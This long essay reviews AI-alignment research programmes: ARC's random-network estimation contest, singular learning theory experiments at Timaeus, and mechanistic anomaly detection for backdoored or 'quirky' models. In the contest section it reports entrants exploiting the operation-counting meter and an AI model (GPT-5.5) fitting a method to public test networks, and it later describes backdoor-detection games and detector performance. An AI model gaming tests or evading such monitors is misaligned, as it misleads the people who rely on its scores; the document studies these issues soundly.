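The hypothetical rows come from an entrant called trim_qewas, who wanted to know how well a formula-based method could do if its internal estimates were perfect. Brute force gives the true values for a test network, so the entrant substituted them into a running estimator at every layer and recorded the score. That score is a ceiling for any idea that works by improving those estimates.

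jamesrahenry concluded from these ceilings that formula-based methods as a class lose Phase 1. This is right for methods that track only means and covariances, since even a perfect one would score 12 against the leader's 35. But a perfect method that also tracked each neuron's skewness and kurtosis would beat the leader easily. It had looked uncompetitive next to an even better score, which AIcrowd later removed from the board. So the measurements leave room for better formulas, even at this depth, though nobody knows how to get near the ceiling.

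Correcting only part of an estimate can also make it worse. When trim_qewas corrected only the variances, the estimate became 8.5 times worse, because errors in a tuned formula partly cancel one another. This fits poorly with a theory in which an estimate should improve as it uses more facts about the network.

Fitting a predictor in advance did not work well even on random networks. The entrant keenanpepper trained a formula-like model on 499,000 of them, and it scored three times worse than plain sampling. The model's most elaborate component used 61 per cent of the computation and had almost no effect on the answer.

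In the simplest discovery, the entrant pscamillo found that a formula tracking only means and covariances gives final averages that are slightly too high, and that multiplying them all by 0.9921 cuts the squared error to about a third. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, this correction was as accurate as full third-order propagation at that depth and took one five-hundredth of the compute. Another entrant later arrived at 0.9928, and nobody has derived the factor from the equations.

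### Prizes for scores and prizes for ideas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allocated four-fifths of the main prize money by score. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the remaining fifth was for contributions that most improved ARC's understanding, preferably its mechanistic understanding. ARC was less interested in methods that relied heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance work or indecipherable code from language models, although these were mostly what won places on the leaderboard.

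Team Puffi dealt with this by submitting two entries, both described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. One was designed to score well. The other was a mechanistic entry based on ARC's paper, and the team knew it would not do well. It changes how cumulant propagation compresses its information after each layer. The team measured its error as 48 per cent lower than that of ARC's fourth-order method, with about one two-hundredth of the computation. It still scored worse than plain sampling, and 18 times worse than the team's other entry.

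The entry for score used the geometric directions but also had a mechanistic part. A formula tracked the first nine layers, and the team used it to correct the sampled averages at the end, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent. Several other entrants found similar uses for formulas that were too inaccurate to give the answer on their own.

The two kinds of prize were not fully separate either. ARC said it would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for new mechanistic ideas among them. This saves time for a small group, since twenty participants published findings on Phase 1 and one report ran to 82 pages. But a method's score then affects how soon ARC reads about it, and a promising idea can score very badly, as Team Puffi's did.

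### The cost meter and the public test networks

ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the program that counted operations. An entrant called mliston found an operation for which the program counted multiplications but not additions, so an entry could do roughly twice as much computation as the budget allowed. mliston used this flaw, reported it to AIcrowd and declared the resulting score, then 11th on the leaderboard, invalid.

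The scores of honest entries also depended on how the meter counted computation. Partway through Phase 1, AIcrowd began counting high-precision arithmetic double. *Phase 1 write-up*, a report on a stabilised form of cumulant propagation, records that this raised one entry's score from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, although the method had not changed. In Phase 1, entrants could also do calculations outside the meter, which were counted by the number of seconds they took. AIcrowd banned this for Phase 2.

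Some entrants also targeted the public test networks. AIcrowd graded each entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the participant marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every hidden network but varying numbers on the public ones, which would be very unlikely unless someone had tailored the entry to the public networks. AIcrowd replied that only results on newly generated networks would decide the prizes. According to jamesrahenry, a fair number of entrants worked only on the public 50, some through hundreds of submissions. Another entrant reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted a method to the public networks and that a second model discovered this in an audit.

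Those 50 networks were also unusually easy. When an entrant drew 20,000 random sets from the full collection, only 0.19 per cent were as easy as the public set. The ranking on new networks may therefore differ from the public ranking, even among entrants who played fair.

When Phase 1 ended, AIcrowd removed the two leading entries, whose scores were about 440 and 6,800 times better than plain sampling. According to the census, it gave no public explanation. Entrants had already worked out that no technique they knew of could be that accurate. Anyone who used the leaderboard as evidence of what is possible would have been wrong for several weeks.

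### Cumulant methods in Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete. This change reduces the third-order error in Wu and colleagues' formula from 1/512 to 1/262,144. Formulas then beat sampling without any new ideas. ARC's starter example, which tracks only means and covariances, scored about three times better than sampling on the new networks.

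504aldo, a one-person team in about tenth place, beat the starter example by a factor of 73 and sampling by a factor of about 200. The team published its code, measurements and 25 failed ideas while the contest was still running.

The third-order cumulants of 1,024 neurons form a table with more than a billion entries. ARC's method avoids writing out the table by storing a separate contribution from each earlier layer, but at this size it would have used 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo used a simpler selection of terms from ARC's reference code and rearranged the algebra so that each contribution needed four large matrix multiplications per layer instead of about seven. The rearrangement reduced the share of the budget used from 83 to 50 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

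The next layer uses only a small part of the billion-entry table: each neuron's skewness, and one number for each ordered pair of neurons. But later layers' values depend on the other entries, so the error became 45 times worse when 504aldo discarded them.

Tracking fourth-order cumulants in full took too much computation. 504aldo found that replacing one important part of them with the covariances, multiplied by a single number for each layer, halved the error with almost no extra computation. No one knows why this works. Another entrant tested the rule in a different estimator and found that it held almost exactly at the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities, and corrected a mislabelled covariance that the exchange had revealed. The rule clearly improves 504aldo's estimator, but it may not hold for random networks in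 general.

After these steps, 504aldo's accuracy stopped improving, but the score fell by almost half over the next seven versions, entirely because the arithmetic took less compute. When the code became public, one reader counted 13 exact copies under other people's names, so the number of entries overstates the number of independent attempts. Somebody else gained 14 places by changing one constant that controls how the program multiplies matrices.

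On 10 September, the leader had a lower error than 504aldo thought this type of method could reach, and used less than two-thirds of the compute. 504aldo did not know how the leader had done it.

### Which results could change ARC's plans

The contest as a whole passes the test for drift because its outcome could have changed ARC's plans. ARC said in its announcement that it expected good algorithms for random networks to exist, and that if they did not, it wanted to find out sooner and give up on the project.

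ARC's prediction about the winners was a weaker test. ARC predicted that the best possible algorithm would be mechanistic, so the success of samplers in Phase 1 shows only that nobody found such an algorithm in the time available. The success of cumulant methods in Phase 2 is weak support for the prediction, because the organisers chose the network shape to favour those methods after seeing the earlier results. The deeper networks were the harder test of the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold at any depth. A standing prize for a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 256 × 32 networks would have continued that test.

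The ceilings on formula-based methods also pass the test, although the actual figures give ARC little reason to change course. If methods with perfect skewness and kurtosis had still done worse than sampling, ARC would have had good reason to look for another way to describe deep networks. jamesrahenry's measurements of the depth at which sampling overtakes formulas are useful for the same reason. That depth rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024, in the direction Wu and colleagues conjectured. Phase 1's networks were almost exactly at this crossover point.

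The geometric designs are good mathematics, but they mostly fail the test. The matching sampling principle uses random sampling as the standard, so a sampler that is several times better neither supports nor refutes it. Such a sampler also doesn't help with ARC's original problem, because 66,048 evenly spread inputs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a billion. Hilton and colleagues noted in December that sampling methods of this general kind, known as quasi-Monte Carlo, often beat random sampling without being mechanistic. A leaderboard score doesn't show whether a method is mechanistic, so ARC's researchers have to read the methods.

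Theorists have yet to explain the factor of 0.992. ARC's no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason for it, and the calculation is simple enough to study. A derivation might show how to replace the computationally demanding third-order terms with something that takes much less compute. Until somebody derives the factor, it is only a calibration for networks of one shape, and a third or fourth team fitting it again would not affect ARC's work.

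504aldo's results are the most useful to the theoretical core. To follow a network through training, ARC will have to decide which cumulants an estimator should keep. In the case 504aldo measured, some could be compressed, some could be replaced by a rule, and others had to stay. A failure to improve on ARC's methods would also have been informative, because ARC was very confident that they could be improved. However, the contest used only random weights, so no entrant had to find structure that training had added.

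The organisers have promised a report that classifies the submitted methods, and they planned a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference for 11 and 12 December 2026. The only change they have publicly tied to the entries is the new shape of the Phase 2 networks. In December, Hilton and colleagues attributed ARC's shift of effort towards conceptual work to the failed conjecture about beating sampling, not to the contest. They also regretted spending so much of their own time on a formal problem that AI systems were likely to solve soon. The contest gave a problem of that kind to other people, although three of ARC's researchers, including Christiano, sat on its organising committee.

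## Developmental interpretability and its tests of singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability studies how training builds the structure that the random networks in ARC's contest lacked. Researchers save copies of a network at many points during training, measure how the geometry of the loss landscape around it changes between copies, and try to match those changes to new mechanisms inside the network. They hope eventually to detect a dangerous ability or aim as it forms, and to choose training data that prevents it.

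Developmental interpretability researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, to decide which geometry to measure. Daniel Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, proposed applying it to alignment, and Timaeus started in October 2023 to pursue the idea. Jesse Hoogland, who ran Timaeus, said in a 2024 podcast interview (Filan's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*) that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus scaled up the tools, trained models and ran experiments.

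### The learning coefficient

A network's loss measures how badly it fits its data, and training searches for weights that make the loss small. Classical statistics assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single best setting of the weights at the bottom. In a neural network, many settings of the weights give the same function, so the best settings form curves and surfaces that may cross one another. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to derive formulas that replace the classical ones in such cases.

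His central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

where *c* is a constant and *m*, the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. A smaller λ means that more settings are nearly as good as the best one.

In a model with a single weight *w*, a loss of *w*² stays below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval is ten times as long for the flatter loss, *w*⁴.

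An ordinary bowl-shaped loss with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a two-weight example with a smaller λ, the loss *a*²*b*². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. It has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2, whereas the bowl *a*² + *b*² has λ = 1. With both weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.0001, the nearly optimal region has an area of about 0.22 for the cross and 0.0003 for the bowl.

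### Why the theory predicts stages

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and moves it towards the ones that fit as examples arrive. After *n* examples, a region of weights has probability proportional to e^(−*F*), where *F* is called the free energy. For a small region around a good solution with average loss *L*,

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded term

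The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. The fit penalty grows faster, so a simple but inaccurate solution can have the lowest total penalty early on but not later.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 per example and λ = 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 30. After 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 units of free energy and the extra complexity costs 184, so the simple solution leads by 84. After 30,000 examples, the better fit is worth 300 and the complexity costs 206, so the complicated solution leads by 94. The lead changes near 20,000. Because probability depends exponentially on *F*, the odds go from e^84 to 1 for one solution to e^94 to 1 for the other, with only a short period in which both are plausible. (This leaves out the bounded terms.)

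A Bayesian learner may therefore go through a series of sudden switches, typically towards lower loss and higher λ. But developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows one path towards lower loss using small batches of data. In 2023 Chen and colleagues proposed that when SGD moves abruptly from one plateau to another, a Bayesian learner would make a corresponding switch at some number of examples. Watanabe's theorems don't cover SGD, so the experiments on real networks test this hypothesis.

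### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues introduced a local version of λ in 2023, the local learning coefficient (LLC), together with a way to estimate it around a trained network. A computer takes a noisy random walk near the trained weights, with the loss and a tether both pulling it back, and records how far the loss rises on average:

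estimate of λ = *n*β × (average loss on the walk − loss at the trained weights)

The setting β controls how strongly the walk avoids high loss. If we ignore the tether in the one-weight examples, the average loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴. Multiplying by *n*β gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

Timaeus reported in its first progress update, in February 2024, that the estimator was accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear step between layers, and their exact coefficients can be calculated algebraically. Comparing the estimates with these exact values properly tested the estimator, but it did not test whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner.

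Nobody knows the true learning coefficients of transformers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without known values, it can be hard to tell whether the random walk used for estimation has run long enough, and tuning its settings can take a lot of computation. Comparisons between estimates made with the same settings are probably more reliable than the individual estimates.

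### Stages in small transformers

Chen and colleagues first looked for stages in a toy network that compresses many features into a few dimensions, where they could work out the possible solutions mathematically. The LLC detected the transitions between them. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues studied two transformers, a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter model that learned to do linear regression from examples in its prompt.

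The language model had two layers with eight attention heads each. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Changes in the LLC divided the model's training into stages, some with boundaries that did not show up in the loss. In an early 2025 review of this work, Timaeus matched the stages to patterns in text, such as pairs of words that often occur together and, in later stages, phrases repeated from earlier in a passage.

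The hypothesis could have failed here, because the LLC might have changed smoothly, or at times that matched no other change in the network. But some transitions were slow when measured in training steps, so Timaeus stopped calling them phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. The experiment thus changed the researchers' beliefs, but it also weakened their claim, since a slow transition no longer counts against it.

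Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that could either memorise the regression tasks in their training data or learn a general method. The models memorised the tasks when there were few and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, so the free-energy formula accounts for all three outcomes. The explanation is neat, but the researchers had already observed the temporary solution when they proposed it.

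### Finding a circuit

A single LLC for a whole network gives little information about where the network's structure is. In 2024 George Wang and colleagues refined the LLC by freezing all the weights except those in one attention head, or by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text. Hoogland told Filan that the refined LLC followed different curves over training for heads with different functions. Two heads that both continued repeated phrases had similar curves on ordinary text but different ones on computer code, and further analysis showed that one specialised in syntax.

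One version of the measurement compared the model with a one-layer model. After the second stage of training, the coefficient from this version began to fall for the first layer while still rising for the second, which suggested that memorised phrases were moving between layers. The team checked some cases and found that the phrases had moved. It then disabled heads and the connections between them, and found that heads in the two layers worked together to match nested brackets and quotation marks. The team called this the multigram circuit.

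Here the team used the LLC as an instrument to look for a circuit, then confirmed what they found by disabling parts of the network. Finding no circuit would not have been a reason to revise singular learning theory. Hoogland also thought that other techniques could sort the heads into the same groups.

### Billions of parameters

In early 2025 Timaeus reported that it could estimate LLCs in models with billions of parameters. It had expected larger models to need far more samples from the random walk, but a few hundred samples from a handful of walks often gave consistent results. Borrowing methods from modern optimisers made the settings easier to choose. Timaeus said this progress had removed its main worries about tractability, but acknowledged that it didn't show the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make those models safer.

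Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy. Several short walks that stay close to the trained weights could agree with one another and still miss part of the valley, and at this scale there are no exact values to check them against.

### Susceptibilities and spectroscopy

Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in 2025, borrowing the term from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a field. A susceptibility is an estimate of how part of a network would respond if one kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. For a head *C* and a word *y* that follows a context *x*, the formula is

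χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

where φ is how much the loss rises when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on that one word, and *L* is the average loss over all text. The same random walk supplies the covariance, so nobody has to retrain the model.

In the 3-million-parameter model, the second-largest pattern in these responses linked repeated phrases, such as "the cat" appearing twice, to the induction circuit. This group of attention heads predicts that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before. Researchers already understood the circuit well, so it was a good check on the tool.

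Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed responses for 780,000 pieces of text and found 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as words that open a sentence or brackets in multiple-choice questions. The clusters stayed coherent in related models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders, a different and widely used interpretability method, had found in a somewhat larger model. This is decent evidence that susceptibilities detect something real, but it doesn't explain what the other half of the clusters are.

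Gordon and colleagues also proposed a mathematical explanation for why clusters form. They split the distribution of text into "modes", patterns that explain why certain words follow certain contexts, and proved that the response to any word is a weighted sum of the responses to its modes. Words that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be close together. But the modes of real text depend on its full distribution, which nobody knows, so the claim that each cluster reflects a strong mode remains a hypothesis.

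### Choosing what a network learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) inverted the susceptibilities χ. If χ predicts how a small change in data alters a network's structure, its inverse should give the change in data that produces a desired structure. This gave them predictions that retraining could refute.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the same small language model. They found the words most closely linked to the circuit and trained four models at each of four weights on those words (zero, one, two and four). A weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Higher weights made it form sooner and more strongly, and the models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, where normal models usually had one. The result is clear, but many theories would predict that removing a pattern from the training signal usually prevents a model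 from learning it.

The second experiment was a better test of singular learning theory. Transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could fit this data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. When two solutions fit equally well, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower λ, so raising the LLC of one solution should make training more likely to produce the other.

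Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design two sets of extra examples, then trained 100 models on each. They measured each model's accuracy on the missing strings to see which rule it had learned. A model that counts scores near zero on these strings, while one that checks nesting scores near one.

| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
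|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | rises for nesting | rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | rises for counting | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings shifted training in the predicted direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler, not by making counting more complicated as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggested that their formula holds only for very small changes in the data and that their change was too large.

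So one of the theory's predictions about the LLC was wrong, but in both cases the solution whose relative LLC fell became more common. The simpler explanation, that adding any near-misses has this effect, would not easily account for the result. Both sets consist of strings whose counts differ by two, so they should not push models in opposite directions if only that mattered. However, the experiment involved only one small task and two interventions.

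### Reinforcement learning

Watanabe's theorems cover models that learn to predict data. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards for its actions, which also affect what data it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a free-energy formula for this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replacing loss. At a global optimum, the theorem requires that no possible course of events earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, which is true when each action's outcome is certain.

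Their formula predicts that training moves from simple behaviour with high regret to complicated behaviour with low regret, and that the LLC rises at each step. They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner 40 per cent of the time and in a random square otherwise. There were only 14,520 possible positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

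The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues called the graph, in which regret steps down while the LLC steps up, "opposing staircases".

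A drop in the LLC would have counted against the theory, because a Bayesian learner has no reason to start with a solution that is both worse and more complicated. But the prediction was not very risky, because going straight to the cheese takes more information than wandering up and left, and most measures of complexity would probably be higher for it too. The number of stages is weaker evidence than their order, because Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions.

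They also varied how much the mouse lost by arriving late. When delay mattered less, so that the simple behaviour cost less, the mouse took longer to leave the first phase. The formula implies this too, since the switch comes when

*n*/log *n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

Predicting the training step of each switch would be a much harder test. It would also require knowing how SGD steps correspond to *n*, which Elliott and colleagues say is still unknown.

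The result matters for alignment because the same equation implies that, if a misaligned solution is simple enough, training may favor it over a better but more complicated one until the learner has seen a great deal of data. If one of the runs had stopped at step 2,000, the mouse would have learned to go to the corner when its designers wanted it to go to the cheese.

### Mathematics that followed the experiments

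The experiments have given mathematicians new quantities and problems to study. One is the LLC, which entered deep learning as something to measure and now has a theoretical literature. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives a method for finding the exact local coefficient of any loss that is a polynomial in two variables. These results concern models much simpler than language models, but they give experimenters more cases for checking their estimators.

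Levine later used "Opposing staircases" as the name of an open problem about connecting the Bayesian theory with SGD, in a piece written to recruit mathematicians to AI safety.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, made progress on a related question: how long noisy training stays with one solution before it crosses a barrier to another that is equally good. Their process follows the slope of the loss with random noise of temperature *T*. If the barrier has height *h* and the model has *d* weights, the average waiting time for small *T* is

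*C* · *T*^(λ − *d*/2) · (log 1/*T*)^(*m* − 1) · e^(*h*/*T*)

where *C* depends on the shape of the valley and the barrier. A smaller λ makes the wait longer. At *T* = 0.01, lowering λ by 1 multiplies it by 100 if nothing else changes. Murfet's agenda had mostly used λ to describe where a learner ends up, and this theorem relates it to time.

The theorem assumes noise of the same strength in every direction, but the noise in SGD depends on the data and the current weights. Wang and Zhu leave that case open. Their result also doesn't explain the stages in the experiments above, where the loss or regret fell from one solution to the next.

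### Criticisms and replies

One objection was that some people called any S-shaped loss curve a "phase transition". Such curves can have simpler causes that don't involve a Bayesian learner. Suppose a network's output depends on the product of two weights that both start near zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so they grow slowly, then quickly, and level off when the product is right.

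Supporters of the agenda replied by distinguishing abrupt changes in training from switches in the Bayesian probabilities. They argued that, with enough data, a drop in loss corresponds to a Bayesian switch as long as the LLC is higher afterwards. The LLC can be estimated, so this claim is testable. However, the critic who raised the simple example suspected that it also had a Bayesian switch. If so, finding an abrupt change and a Bayesian switch together does not show that one explains the other.

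The gap between Bayesian learning and SGD is the more serious problem, and the researchers acknowledge it. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis, but cite earlier evidence that SGD tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Levine notes that Khan and Rue derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian rule, but calls it an open question whether the theory predicts which solutions SGD selects.

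How much this matters depends on what the theory is used for. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each saved network as its own small Bayesian model and uses that model to study the network. This assumes only that the geometry near the weights reflects how the network works, which experimenters can check against known circuits. Predicting which solution training will reach requires much stronger assumptions about SGD.

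In a broader critique published in 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise to examples they have not seen. Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples approaches λ/*n* as the data grows without limit. Skalse thought that a theory of what networks do with limited data must explain why they favour the kinds of functions that describe the real world.

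The one-weight model shows why λ alone can't do this. Replacing *w* with *u*³ gives a model that can represent the same functions, but the loss *w*² becomes *u*⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. A designer could give a useless function a low λ in the same way. A low λ therefore means that a function is simple for this architecture, but it doesn't explain why that kind of simplicity suits real problems.

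The agenda's defenders say they want to know only which of several internal solutions a given network will learn. They regard Timaeus's experiments as a check that the LLC reflects real features of networks before anyone relies on it for safety. The bracket experiment fits this narrower aim because it changed only the data and kept the architecture the same. Skalse's objection still holds against anyone who presents the theory as a full explanation of generalisation.

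### How Timaeus judged its progress

In February 2024 Timaeus named two main uncertainties. The first was whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at a useful scale and whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models. The second was how common phase transitions were and whether Timaeus could detect them. After four months of work it considered both much smaller. It no longer expected all structure to form in stages, but thought enough important structure did. It also said it was short of senior researchers who could set research directions.

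A year later Timaeus, which had grown from four people at its founding to eight, wrote that it had verified key predictions of the theory. It also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within six to twelve months. "Verified" is fair for small networks learning in stages that the LLC can detect, but too strong for the claim that SGD follows the free-energy formula, which Timaeus researchers still described as open in 2026.

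In June 2026 Murfet and Hoogland helped found Resolution, which brought Timaeus's researchers together with debate theorists. The founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale. They thought singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be.

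By then Murfet wanted the mathematics to advance faster. He and his co-founders argued that theory offers better ways to tell which research directions are promising, and said a proof was worth a thousand experiments. That ratio overrates proofs in general, but it is about right for the question of SGD. Theorists would learn little from another small network whose LLC rises in steps, but a version of Wang and Zhu's formula for the noise in SGD would predict a waiting time that experimenters could measure.

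## Why experiments drift from the theory, and when that is a fault

The experiments in an agenda with a small theoretical core are likely to drift from the theory. Outside researchers choose work that they can finish, score and publish. The core's main question changes faster than outsiders hear about it, and the few people in the core have time to read only a handful of results. Most experiments therefore end up answering questions that are no longer relevant to the theory.

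Work on mechanistic anomaly detection looks like a clear example. ARC's theory prompted a series of careful experiments, and just over a year after the last one, ARC reported that it had mostly set the subject aside.

### Alice, Bob and the diamond

The idea grew out of an earlier ARC problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what would look right to a person. In ARC's standard example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. If a thief swaps the vault's diamond for a good fake, the model correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, even if it represents the theft internally.

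In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in late 2022, Christiano proposed a way to catch this. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond really stayed put and explain why the model predicts a diamond in them. They would then flag any new prediction that this explanation does not cover. The same method might expose a model that behaved well in training for one reason and later acts for a different one. At the time, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations this way.

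Christiano also listed problems for experimenters. The cleanest was a game in which a defender commits to a detection method, an attacker then hides a backdoor (a trigger for bad behaviour) in a model, and the defender has to recognise the inputs that set it off. Christiano wrote that if defenders could reliably win, it would be a "meaningful update" about whether anyone can tell a model's mechanisms apart.

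EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, studied an easier version of the problem with no attacker. In December 2023 it published a paper on "quirky" language models, trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. One experiment tested whether a detector given only Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's harder questions from Alice's. The detector scored 0.95 on average, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

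A detector could get a perfect score on this task just by spotting the word "Alice". The team therefore switched to 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and let the detectors learn from only four of the Alice-like ones. On Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the original method then did significantly worse. Of the methods that judged one question at a time, the best scored 0.87. It measured how far the model's activations *x* were from their average μ on trusted questions, allowing for their usual spread Σ:

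*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

With a single activation, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A method that could also examine the whole batch of unlabelled test questions reached 0.94.

Neither method uses an explanation in ARC's sense. EleutherAI also tried methods closer to the theory, which estimate how much each attention head affects the answer and look for unusual patterns. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat the methods that looked only at activations.

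Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) kept a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a final check in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The best method's average score fell from 0.94 on Mistral to 0.79 on Llama, and outside arithmetic many of the detectors did little better than chance. Llama had picked up Bob's habits less thoroughly than Mistral, which explains part of the drop. But the detectors also failed on some tasks where Llama had clearly picked them up, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

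It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. On Mistral, the best one did nearly as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.93) as on those where they would differ (0.96), so it was not just responding to wrong answers. It may have been responding to the type of name, which the model had to recognise to switch behaviour, rather than to a different way of reasoning.

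Even a score of 0.95 would be too low for the rare failures that concern ARC. A detector with about that score might catch 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of normal cases. If one case in 10,000 is anomalous, fewer than one in a thousand flagged cases would be a real anomaly. Johnston and colleagues thought that such detectors might be useful where little is at stake. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results discouraging and said the group was giving the work lower priority.

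### What reached ARC

These results had no visible effect on ARC. In October 2024, while the experiments were still running, Hilton (2024) described anomaly detection in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* as the most promising way to tell a model's mechanisms apart. In June 2026 Winer, writing for ARC, listed it as an optional part of the plan and said it was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked out why models perform well. He could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. That August, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC had not developed the idea recently because the bottleneck was probably finding explanations at all. Neither Winer nor Christiano mentioned the failed detectors.

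This was reasonable given how ARC works. Hilton explained that when a method's success depends on unknown facts about future AI systems, ARC assumes the worst instead of extrapolating from today's systems. A good score would not have reassured ARC, because a detector that worked on Mistral could still fail on a later model. A bad score was little evidence about detectors based on explanations, because nobody had built one. Judging by ARC's published plans, no score between 0.5 and 1 would have changed its next step, so these experiments met the test for drift from the start.

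### How well the argument for drift holds

Outside researchers prefer work they can score, and some say so openly. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, proposed building steadily harder benchmarks and better detectors instead of looking for a principled definition of a model's "reasons". They expected quick gains from standard machine-learning methods and hoped to interest researchers who do not work on catastrophic risk. They also admitted that the subject had no well-defined problem statement and that all the benchmarks might be poor proxies for real cases. Mark Xu, who had developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano at ARC, commented on their draft, so they had not simply misunderstood what ARC wanted.

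The same preference affects which work people hear about. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but concedes that it mostly captured problems people can already write papers about.

But work that people can score need not drift from the theory. ARC progressed faster once it had the goal of beating random sampling, which anyone could score. The anomaly benchmarks were a problem because ARC had no use for the score.

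ARC's questions also change quickly. Winer warned that the two most recent public discussions of the agenda left out much of what ARC now considered central, though the older one, Hilton's, was only 20 months old. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* recounts a physicist's visit in December 2025. He had last followed the field closely in 2022 and knew ARC only for its work on latent knowledge, which he had struggled to turn into experiments on real models. By the time he visited, the agenda had changed.

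Yet the timing of the anomaly experiments does not fit the idea that outsiders were working on an old question. Winer dated the recent rapid change at ARC to about March 2025, and Johnston and colleagues published their results in April. The experimenters gave up on anomaly detection at least a year before ARC said publicly that it had set it aside.

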